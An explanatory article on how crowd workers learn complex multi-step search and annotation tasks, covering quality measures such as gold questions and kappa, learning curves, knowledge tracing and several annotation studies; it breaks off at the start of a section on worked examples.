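# How crowd workers learn complex multi-step tasks, and why errors arise in human computation

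## What human computation is and what makes a task complex

In human computation, people carry out some of the steps of a computation, usually those that machines do badly. In a typical case, a company wants labels for a million photographs. Software sends each photograph to a person, who types what it shows, and then collects the replies. People make mistakes, and many jobs are harder than labelling photographs, so much of the research concerns how people learn to do such work well and how to get reliable results even when they do it badly.

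Human computation is older than electronic machines. Law and von Ahn recount in their 2011 textbook, *Human Computation*, that "computer" once meant a person who calculated for a living. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758. A project that began in 1938 to produce mathematical tables employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. A mathematician broke the formula into simple quantities, gave each person a sheet of explicit instructions and combined the results. To catch mistakes, project leaders sometimes had two people do the same calculation separately while a third compared the results.

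The modern use of the term "human computation" goes back to von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. In their survey *Human Computation*, Quinn and Bederson compared existing definitions and found that they share two conditions. The problem must be one that a computer might some day solve, and the system must direct what people do. Wikipedia does not meet the second condition, because its contributors choose which articles to write. Law and von Ahn also exclude projects such as SETI@home, whose volunteers lend idle computer processors but do none of the computation themselves.

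Crowdsourcing means offering work to anyone who answers an open call. Many people use the term as a synonym for human computation, but human computation does not require an open call. Law and von Ahn count a system as human computation even when it selects its workers through CVs and interviews, so human computation covers both anonymous crowds and hired specialists.

### One question and two ways to organise the work

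An invented example of a multi-step task is finding the first novel published by the author whose book became the film *Blade Runner*. This takes about three searches. The film was based on *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Philip K. Dick wrote that book, and his first published novel was *Solar Lottery*.

The requester is the person or organisation that sets the task and pays for it, such as a firm that needs answers to several thousand such questions. A worker is anyone who does a step for pay. The requester can give the whole question to one worker or build a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which one worker's output is another's input. In a pipeline, one worker would name the novel the film is based on, a second would name its author, a third would look up that author's first published novel, and a fourth would check the result against a source.

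Each of those steps is a microtask, a small piece of work that most people can do right away from short instructions. Microtask marketplaces produce too many answers for every one to be read. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, analysed 27 million microtasks that more than 70,000 workers did on an unnamed commercial marketplace between 2012 and 2016. From 2015 on, requesters there issued about 30,000 microtasks on a median day and more than 900,000 on the busiest.

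### Complex tasks

A worker who receives the whole *Blade Runner* question has to find the steps as well as carry them out. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, studied work of this kind, and they define a complex task by three properties:

- There is a large space of strategies that a worker could use.
- Workers are able to solve the task by discovering and trying strategies.
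- A significant share of unskilled workers still cannot solve it with high accuracy.

The *Blade Runner* question has the first property. A worker could start from the film's credits, an encyclopedia article or a library catalogue, and some routes are worse than others. For example, a list of Dick's novels in the order he wrote them begins with a different title from a list in order of publication. The second property excludes tasks that workers cannot do. Most people could not prove a theorem in advanced geometry whatever approach they tried, so for them it is not a complex task in this sense. Labelling a photograph of a dog lacks the third property because nearly everyone gets it right.

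Whether a task has the third property can be measured. Doroudi and colleagues adapted questions from a search-puzzle website, each of which typically needed several searches, and gave five of them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for microtasks. Workers who received instructions but no training answered correctly 48% of the time, from 67% on the easiest question to 29% on the hardest, and spent a little over eight minutes on each. All were in good standing on the marketplace, since the researchers admitted only workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 98%. However, these results describe the more persistent workers, because only 210 of the 397 people who started in this group finished at least one question, and 150 finished all five. Other groups did better after short training, which supports the claim that workers were capable of the task.

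Complexity in this sense depends on the workers as much as on the task. A reference librarian might find the *Blade Runner* question routine. A scan that half of all radiologists misread, despite having the knowledge to read it, would be complex for radiologists. Hiring specialists therefore changes which tasks are complex, but some tasks will still be complex for them, and the 48% figure does not measure how often they fail at those.

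In a pipeline, the requester must work out the steps beforehand, whereas a complex task leaves that to the worker. Doroudi and colleagues point out that designing a pipeline takes careful engineering for each kind of job. It also assumes that the same steps will work for every item. The *Blade Runner* question can be solved as a chain of steps, but one of the training questions in their study was easiest to solve as three parallel searches, and a requester with thousands of varied questions cannot plan each one separately. Often the requester does not know how to solve the task at all, or the right strategy changes over time, as it does in finding web spam, because spammers adapt.

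The two arrangements can also occur together. In a pipeline, for example, one worker might pick out the findings of a scientific article, a second might summarize them for the general public, and a third might check the summary against the article. Writing the summary may itself be a complex task, with many possible approaches and many workers who do it badly.

### Measuring quality

The most direct measure of quality is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, a requester needs gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. If the firm in the example knows that the answer is *Solar Lottery*, it can mix that question in with the others and see who gets it right. On the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, workers took test tasks with known answers before starting real ones, and the marketplace gave their work a trust score that reflected their accuracy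 on the tests. The researchers had no correct answers for the ordinary questions, so they had to use the trust score as a proxy for accuracy.

That substitution is common and somewhat risky. A gold question shows only how a worker does on that question. Doroudi and colleagues' untrained workers were more than twice as accurate on the easiest question as on the hardest, so a requester who tested them with only the easiest one would have badly overestimated their accuracy on the rest. Somebody must also solve every gold question in advance, which a requester with complex tasks may be unable to do.

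The usual alternative is to measure agreement. The requester gives the same item to two or more workers and checks how often their answers match. Quinn and Bederson list several systems that control quality this way, including reCAPTCHA, which had web users transcribe words from scanned books and showed the same word to more than one person.

Raw agreement overstates how much the workers have in common, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

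κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two workers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that two workers check the same 100 answers to search questions and mark each one "right" or "wrong":

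| | Worker B: right | Worker B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A: right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Worker A: wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. Worker A marks 60% as right and Worker B marks 50%, so by chance both would say "right" on 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the answers and "wrong" on 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. That makes p_e 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

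The correction matters most when one answer dominates. If two workers each mark 95 of the 100 answers as right and never reject the same one, they agree on 90 answers. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Workers can therefore agree 90% of the time without any shared ability to spot a wrong answer.

Cohen's kappa applies to two workers who both sort every item into categories. Crowd work seldom fits this design, because dozens of people may each do only a few items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of workers and with missing data. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements. When workers score summaries from 1 to 5, for example, a requester can use the squared difference between scores, so that scores of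 4 and 5 add 1 to the disagreement and scores of 1 and 5 add 16.

Both formulas use only the workers' replies, not the correct answer, so workers can agree closely and still be inaccurate. For example, 100 answers to the *Blade Runner* question might consist of 30 for *Solar Lottery*, 40 for *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and 30 film titles. Two checkers skim the question, see that it asks for a novel by the author behind *Blade Runner*, and accept all 70 answers that name one of his novels. They agree on every item, so their kappa is 1, but 40 of their 100 verdicts are wrong because they should have rejected the *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* answers.

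Something close to this happened in Doroudi and colleagues' experiment. A common mistake was to stop early and give the result of an intermediate search as the final answer. On the hardest question, 71% of the untrained workers' answers were wrong, and 39% of those wrong answers matched one or two intermediate results that the researchers had identified, beforehand or from the data, as steps toward the solution. These made up about 28% of all answers, almost as many as the 29% that were correct. On the easiest question, such results made up 61% of the wrong answers. These are shared errors, which many workers make in the same direction, so a requester who saw only the answers could easily mistake the agreement for a sign of quality. For one of the five questions, the researchers found no common intermediate answer.

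Low agreement is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that workers are careless or that the question has no single right answer, as when people say which of two summaries they find clearer. These problems also apply to specialists, who may agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook.

### The rise and closure of Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 with the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence". Requesters posted small jobs, typically for a few cents each, and workers chose among them. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site for full-time work after an illness, lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the jobs. The site once had more than 500,000 registered workers, though that number is a poor guide to how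 many were active at any one time.

Researchers could recruit many participants on Mechanical Turk at low cost and short notice. A survey by Vaughan describes how crowdsourcing spread from collecting training data to testing machine learning models, and into research on human-computer interaction. Most controlled experiments on how crowd workers learn took place on Mechanical Turk, so their findings describe people who did short jobs for strangers, usually for little money, and could leave at any time.

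Mechanical Turk's position weakened as competitors appeared. Amazon tried to reposition it in 2018 as a source of labelled data for AI, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* recounts. But AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases and judgements of quality. Researchers in Switzerland also found in 2023 that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to do their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Experiments from 2016 don't have this problem, but workers' scores in later experiments may partly reflect the performance of language models.

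Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. In August, Amazon announced that the site would close, giving no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it shut permanently on 30 September 2026. The Next Web reports that demand for this kind of work has grown, and the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents each. Findings from Mechanical Turk apply only partly to these newer workforces. The structure of a task, such as whether it has a tempting intermediate answer, should matter to anyone who attempts it, but error and drop-out rates depend much more on who the workers are and on what terms they work.

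### Human feedback and reward models

Much of what AI developers now buy is human feedback, which consists of demonstrations, comparisons or scores used to train an AI system. In a demonstration, a worker writes a good answer for the system to imitate. In a comparison, the worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People cannot judge each of the millions of outputs that a system produces in training, so developers use a sample of human judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model gives every output a number. In the most common design, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first of two outputs is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers for the first and second outputs. Equal numbers give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts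 the AI system so that its outputs earn higher numbers. If most workers prefer a fluent answer that wrongly names *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* to a terse one that correctly names *Solar Lottery*, the reward model will tend to learn that preference, and training will make the system more likely to give the wrong answer.

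## How a worker's skill changes with practice

Requesters often collect labels over weeks or months, and workers may judge differently at the end than at the start. Practice can make workers more accurate, or only faster. They can also tire, or slowly change their idea of what counts as a good answer. Early and late labels usually go into the same dataset, so requesters need to know which of these changes occurred.

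### Practice and speed

People get faster at almost any task they repeat, and the gains shrink as they go on. The power law of practice describes this pattern:

T = aN^(−b)

Here T is the time the Nth task takes, a is the time for the first task, and b is a positive number that sets how quickly the time falls. Suppose a worker needs 8 minutes for a first question like the *Blade Runner* one, and b is 0.3. The second question then takes about 6.5 minutes, the tenth takes 4 and the hundredth takes 2. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so the worker saves 4 minutes per question by the tenth and only 2 more by the hundredth. Taking logarithms gives log T = log a − b log N, so the points fall on a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. Researchers often use such a graph to check whether data follow the law.

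The average task time for a group of workers can look like a power law even if no individual worker's time follows one. Suppose that each worker's time falls exponentially, closing a fixed share of the gap to some minimum with each task, and that this share differs from worker to worker. The quick learners then produce most of the early fall in the average and the slow learners produce most of the later fall, which can give the average the long tail of a power law.

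VanLehn's 1996 review *Cognitive Skill Acquisition* divides learning into early, intermediate and late phases. In the early phase, learners read or listen to find out what the task involves before trying it. In the intermediate phase, they solve problems, often by looking back at examples, and discover what they have misunderstood. By the late phase, they no longer make mistakes from misunderstanding, but more practice still makes them faster and reduces slips. A worker answering multi-step search questions might spend the early phase reading the instructions and the intermediate phase finding out that the result of the second search is not yet the answer. After that, the worker mostly gets quicker at typing queries and scanning pages.

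Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, attributes changes in skill to changes in the form of a learner's knowledge. At first, the learner has to recall and interpret facts about the task each time, such as the fact that the first novel an author wrote may not be the first one published. With practice, these facts become procedures that the learner can carry out directly, a process Anderson calls knowledge compilation.

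Speed alone does not show how a worker's thinking has changed. UC Irvine's *Phases of Learning* (2017), which describes research by the psychologist Tenison, notes that theories differ on how much of the speed-up comes from new mental processes and how much from carrying out the old ones more efficiently. Researchers have also found it hard to detect when a person stops working out an answer and starts remembering it. A requester has the same difficulty and less information. A worker whose time falls from 8 minutes to 4 may have found a better way to search, may be doing the same searches faster, or may have stopped checking the result against a source.

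### Estimating skill from right and wrong answers

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, proposed a method that uses answers instead of times. They developed it for tutoring software, which has to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. The method, now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a learner either has mastered a skill or has not. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the method estimates its probability from the learner's answers. It uses four quantities:

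- M is the current probability that the learner has mastered the skill.
- r is the learning rate, the chance that a learner who has not mastered the skill will do so after one more question.
- s is the slip rate, the chance that a learner who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- g is the guess rate, the chance that a learner who has not mastered it answers correctly anyway.

Each answer changes the estimate in two steps. Bayes' rule first gives M*, the probability of mastery in light of the answer:

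After a correct answer: M* = M(1 − s) / [M(1 − s) + (1 − M)g]

After an error: M* = Ms / [Ms + (1 − M)(1 − g)]

The next step allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from the question just answered:

New M = M* + (1 − M*)r

Suppose a worker's starting probability of mastery is 0.2, with a learning rate of 0.15, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.3. If the first answer is correct, M* is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. Adding 0.15 of the remaining 0.57 brings the estimate to about 0.51. Three more correct answers would raise it to 0.80, 0.93 and 0.98.

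If the first answer is wrong, M* is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03, and the learning step raises it to about 0.18. Almost all of that 0.18 comes from the assumption that workers learn from every question. The estimate stays close to 0.18 no matter how many more errors follow, even though a worker who has failed twenty questions in a row is probably not learning from them.

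The same four numbers predict an average learning curve. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* derives its exponential form. With the numbers above, the chance of a correct answer is 0.42 on the first question, 0.69 on the sixth and 0.81 on the eleventh, and it approaches a ceiling of 0.90, which the slip rate sets. Each question closes 15% of the remaining gap to that ceiling. Under a power law, by contrast, the same proportional gain takes more and more questions.

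The method fits crowd tasks less well than school exercises. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an online introduction to the method, Corbett and Anderson wanted the guess rate below 0.3 and the slip rate below 0.1, so the worker in the example is at the edge of those limits. Many crowd tasks ask for a yes or a no, and a worker who guesses at random gets about half of those right. With a guess rate of 0.5, one correct answer raises the estimated probability of mastery from 0.2 to only 0.41. If the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, a correct answer counts as evidence against mastery.

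Complex tasks raise a further problem because workers can use many strategies. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* explains that Bayesian knowledge tracing gives each skill only two states, learned and not learned. A worker might answer questions about first novels from lists arranged by date of writing. This works for authors who published their books in the order they wrote them, but fails for Philip K. Dick, who did not. Bayesian knowledge tracing would treat the correct answers as guesses or the errors as slips, even though the worker consistently uses one strategy that fails on a predictable kind of question. Another worker with the same record might be using a sound strategy carelessly, and would get the same estimate but need different help. A requester could trace "finding the author" and "finding the publication date" as separate skills,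 but would have to work out the steps in advance.

The standard version also has no forgetting, so it can represent a tired worker only as one who happens to slip more often. Many methods for combining workers' answers treat each worker's accuracy as fixed. *Design Problems in Crowdsourcing* (Organisciak, 2015) describes an exception by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, who let a worker's quality vary over time without assuming it would improve.

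### Why an average can rise when nobody improves

Average accuracy often rises with the number of tasks done, but this can happen even if no worker improves, because weaker workers may be more likely to leave. Suppose that 100 workers start a job. Fifty of them are right half the time, and the other 50 are right 80% of the time, so average accuracy is 0.65. Some find the work frustrating and leave, as many did in Doroudi and colleagues' experiments. If 10 of the weaker workers and 40 of the stronger ones remain, average accuracy rises to (10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.74.

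Departures can also hide learning. If 40 of the weaker workers stay and improve to 60%, while only 10 of the stronger ones stay and improve to 85%, the average is still 65%.

Most crowd workers leave quickly. On the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, 52.7% of workers were active on only one day, and the busiest 10% did more than 80% of the tasks. Late answers therefore come from a small and unusual part of the original group. Jain and colleagues advise requesters to issue many items together, partly because workers get better with experience. In their data, the average disagreement score between workers was 0.086 for kinds of task with at least 56 items and 0.169 for those with fewer. Practice might explain the difference, but weaker workers might also have left, or the tasks that requesters issue in large numbers may be easier to agree on.

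Organisciak analysed nearly 23,000 ratings by 157 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether records from museums, libraries and archives were relevant to a search query. He measured accuracy here by agreement with the majority. Accuracy did not rise with the total number of ratings a worker had done, but it rose sharply among workers who had rated more than about 30 records for the same query. Organisciak, too, could not tell whether these workers had improved or whether the more accurate ones had stayed longer.

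The usual remedy is to compare each worker's later answers with their own earlier ones. In the first example above, this would show no change for any of the 50 people who stayed. But it can't show how those who left would have performed if they had continued. If workers tend to stop when they start making mistakes, for example, the people who remain will look less prone to fatigue than the whole group was.

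New workers can also distort a trend. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text expressed stigma for 62% of items. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer accounts for most of the fall, though on a chart of agreement by round it would look as if the annotators had become less careful.

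### Months of simple work

The largest study of long-term crowd work, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found that workers got faster but their accuracy barely changed. It used records from three Mechanical Turk jobs, in which workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether such question-and-answer pairs were correct. The jobs paid about $6 an hour and ran for three to nine months. The researchers focused on workers who did at least 100 tasks, and compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

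| | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' scores changed by about three percentage points on average, some up and some down. For workers who checked answers, the average time per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, following a power law. Workers who wrote image descriptions became slightly more repetitive, and the share of distinct two-word sequences in their text fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. About 7% of them ended up using stock sentences that were true but would fit almost any picture.

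Hata and colleagues had no correct answers for most of these items, so they treated the majority vote as correct. To test this, they judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2% of them. When three new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdicts matched the originals on 99.3%. These checks make it unlikely that a large shared error accounts for the stable scores.

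One explanation for the stability is that workers aim for whatever level earns them their pay. To test this, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 new workers, who judged whether descriptions of images were true. Each task had 58 questions, three of which were gold questions. The software rated workers on their last 30 gold questions and normally rejected a task if the rating was below a threshold, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. About half of each group could see their rating.

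Accuracy hardly differed across the four conditions. Average ratings ranged from 93.3% to 95.2%, and neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect among workers who did more than five tasks. The threshold did change who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it dropped below the mark. With a visible threshold of 70%, almost everyone who fell below it carried on, and many brought their rating back above 96%. This is direct evidence of the selection in the example above, where a strict requester can end up with a more accurate group without making anyone more accurate. However, the gold questions were deliberately obvious. One paired a photograph of a woman in a white dress with the description "A very tall sailboat". The experiment is therefore much better evidence of whether people paid attention than of whether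 they could get better at hard questions.

The researchers also found that workers' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy. Among people who wrote questions and answers for at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. A curve that allowed for an initial adjustment, given data from 200 tasks, reduced the error to 1.4 points because many workers had a very short learning period at the start.

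Workers may have improved more during that learning period than the charts suggest. Each task in the question-writing job consisted of about 14 question-and-answer pairs, so the first five tasks contained around 70. A worker who learned the job over the first ten pairs would have finished learning during the first task, and the average for that task would hide most of the improvement.

The steady accuracy is also weak evidence about complex tasks. Workers who start at 98% accuracy have almost no room to improve, whereas Doroudi and colleagues' untrained workers had plenty. The absence of fatigue may also depend on working conditions. Hata and colleagues suggest that people took breaks or left when they felt tired, as anyone on Mechanical Turk could. Specialists with a weekly quota have less freedom to stop, so the quality of their work may well decline.

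### Judgements that require interpretation

Two 2026 studies of harder judgements reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. They had to identify which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used, and describe the speaker's intentions, the adolescent's reaction and the possible consequences. The researchers counted psychologists and communication specialists as experts, and adolescents, parents and teachers as non-experts.

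Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Five annotators labelled each dialogue, and the comparison between the first and last rounds covered 150 different dialogues. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 minutes in the first round to 5.86 in the last. Annotators also rated themselves more competent and confident.

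The evidence on quality is weaker. Agreement on techniques, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, did not change significantly, going from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among non-experts. Experts listed 3.27 possible consequences per text in the last round, up from 2.28, while the number for non-experts barely changed. The longer lists may be better, and the researchers' analysis of the wording found more detail and a broader perspective, but there was no correct list to compare them with.

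To see whether the later labels were more useful, Markiewicz and colleagues used each set to teach language models to detect the techniques. They scored the models by Jaccard similarity, the number of techniques that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using the early labels and 0.536 using the later ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on each full set, scored 0.268 and 0.275 respectively. These gains are small, and there was no clear difference when the researchers required only two of the five annotators to have chosen a technique, instead of three.

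The study's design makes it hard to attribute the changes to practice. The annotators saw the same 30 texts twice within about a month, so they may have remembered some of them, and this familiarity could have saved time. After the first round, they also had a calibration session. Its organisers avoided discussing particular texts but answered questions and cleared up misunderstandings, which may have changed how people labelled. There was also no control group of annotators who labelled the 30 texts twice, a month apart, without doing the main work in between. Such a group would have shown how much change to expect from repetition and the calibration session alone.

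The calibration session also affects the model results. The researchers tested the models on labels from the main round. Those labels and the final labels came after the session, while the early labels came before it. A model trained on the final labels might therefore do better because those labels follow the same conventions as the test labels, even if they are no more accurate than the early ones.

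Annotators worked faster, but their average workload score on a standard questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6. They reported more mental effort and frustration, and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a stage of learning in which people become more aware of their mistakes. Boredom with texts they had already labelled would also explain the increase. In interviews, most annotators said that judging the texts had become easier, but one found the later texts more ambiguous and took longer over them.

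The other study found a steep decline in agreement. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. All three were native speakers and had practised on 65 tweets beforehand. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh, measured with a version of kappa for several raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets.

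The researchers suspected that the students had begun to label without much thought, so they looked for longer runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. But some runs occur by chance. The finished dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets in those proportions arrive in random order, even a perfectly attentive annotator would produce an average run of 1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²), or about 1.6 labels. With 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the average would be about 1.85. Longer runs could therefore mean less attention, but they would also appear if the later tweets were less varied or if a student had started to call more borderline tweets neutral.

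The students' increasing speed does not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice batch to under 9 by the sixth, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off. The total workload was also modest. Labelling 3,565 tweets at 9 to 20 seconds each takes roughly 9 to 20 hours, which the students spread over ten weeks.

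The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a frame of mind, and that each student's criteria shifted between sessions. The university calendar may explain the gaps, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester.

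The fall in agreement may be partly due to other changes during the semester, because the three labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the effect of the gap from those other changes. Students who label the same tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together, and timestamps don't record whether they talked. The tweets had no independently established answers, so it is unclear whether one, two or all three students became less accurate.

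Both studies are small. Their participants were not typical crowd workers, and most were not hired specialists either. Still, the studies show that a requester can learn little from an improvement in speed. People got faster in both, but agreement among experts rose slightly in one and fell sharply in the other.

### Telling learning, fatigue and a shifting standard apart

A requester who wants to know why a worker's answers have changed can plan for this before the work starts. Three precautions help: hidden repeats, a random order of items, and gold questions from beginning to end. A hidden repeat is an item that the worker has already labelled and that comes back later without warning. Learning, fatigue and a shifting standard should leave different traces:

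| | Accuracy on gold questions | Changed answers on hidden repeats | After a long break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | Mostly from wrong to right | Improvement mostly remains |
| Fatigue | Falls | Often in no consistent direction | Accuracy recovers |
| Shifting standard | Changes mainly on borderline items | Mostly in one direction | Change remains |

Suppose a worker checks 100 answers to search questions, gets the same 100 again a month later mixed in with new ones, and changes 20 verdicts. If ten go from "right" to "wrong" and ten go the other way, the worker is inconsistent but no stricter or more lenient than before. If 18 of the 20 go from "right" to "wrong", the worker has become stricter. Gold questions then show whether this is an improvement. The worker's score will rise if they have learned to reject intermediate results such as *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*,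 and fall if they have started to reject correct answers for bad spelling. Tired workers sometimes fall back on one default answer, which also shifts verdicts in one direction, so it helps to look at their work again after a rest.

How often people change their answers depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The language was formulaic, so the same phrases came back weeks or months later. The specialist had no record of the earlier decisions, but chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached words to the same place in the sentence every time. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, since repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Among Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, agreement between a person's first and second labels for the same texts averaged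 an alpha of only 0.442. Experts scored 0.514 and non-experts 0.394.

The annotators assigned almost the same total number of techniques in both rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but they used "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often in the second. The most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a move from vague, intuitive categories to more precise ones. The annotators could also have simply come to prefer one name over the other, and without gold questions nobody can tell which explanation is right.

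Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a similar pattern in one expert, who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the chain of events. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both readings followed much the same sequence of roles but started it one step apart, whereas carelessness would probably have produced a less orderly difference. The result comes from a single reader, but it suggests that expertise does not prevent a standard from shifting. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hate speech annotation by Abercrombie and others, who found that annotators agreed less with their own earlier labels as time passed. In a 2025 paper, Abercrombie and colleagues recommend measuring this self-agreement to separate differences of opinion from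 noise.

Hidden repeats work only if workers do not remember the items. Thirty dialogues that each took six minutes are easier to remember than a few tweets among thousands. A longer gap between repeats makes the items harder to remember, but it also leaves more time for other things to change.

If a requester sends the easy questions first, accuracy will fall even when every worker stays just as alert throughout. Shuffling the questions separately for each worker puts every question early for some workers and late for others. The requester can then compare answers to the same question at different stages of the work. In the Setswana study, all three students worked through the batches in the same order, so a change in the tweets would have affected all of them at the same point.

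Changes to the instructions can also look like learning. The three annotators in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) searched political texts for arguments with an unstated premise. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third. Between those sets, the researchers rewrote the guidelines, required annotators to write out each premise and conclusion, and narrowed the range of topics. Supervision has a similar effect. Markiewicz and colleagues report that Bassi and colleagues (2025) found that people labelling persuasion techniques changed their behaviour significantly while supervisors guided them. Requesters can avoid mistaking the effect of better guidelines for the effect of practice by keeping the instructions fixed during a comparison, or at least recording when they change.

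Gold questions need to continue after any entry test, because the test measures only how well a worker performs at the start. Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters can use fewer of them once a worker has proved reliable. This seems reasonable for simple image tasks, where accuracy barely changed over months. For judgements like those in the two 2026 studies, cutting back would remove the main way of finding out that a good worker's performance has changed.

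Even when a requester includes gold questions regularly, they reveal only fairly large changes in one worker's accuracy. Suppose a worker's true accuracy is 80% throughout, and the requester includes 50 gold questions early on and 50 near the end. The two scores will often differ by 8 points through luck alone, and a gap of up to about 16 points would not be unusual. With 500 questions at each stage, luck could still produce a gap of about 5 points, more than the average change of 3 points that Hata and colleagues observed. Few requesters can afford 1,000 gold questions per worker, especially when specialists have to write the answers. Pooling results across workers helps, as long as the requester compares the same workers at both stages.

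## Learning from worked examples, practice and other workers' solutions

Practice can be a slow way to learn a complex task, since a worker with a poor strategy may repeat it many times before finding a better one. A requester can instead show new workers how someone else solved a similar problem. A worked example is a step-by-step solution that a learner studies instead of solving the problem. One for the *Blade Runner* question might read:

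1. Search for the book behind the film. It is *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*
2. Look up the author, Philip K. Dick.
3. Find a list of his novels and check that it follows the order of publication, because the question asks for the first one published.
4. Confirm the date of the earliest title in a second source. *Solar Lottery* came out in 1955.

### Why reading a solution can teach more than attempting the problem

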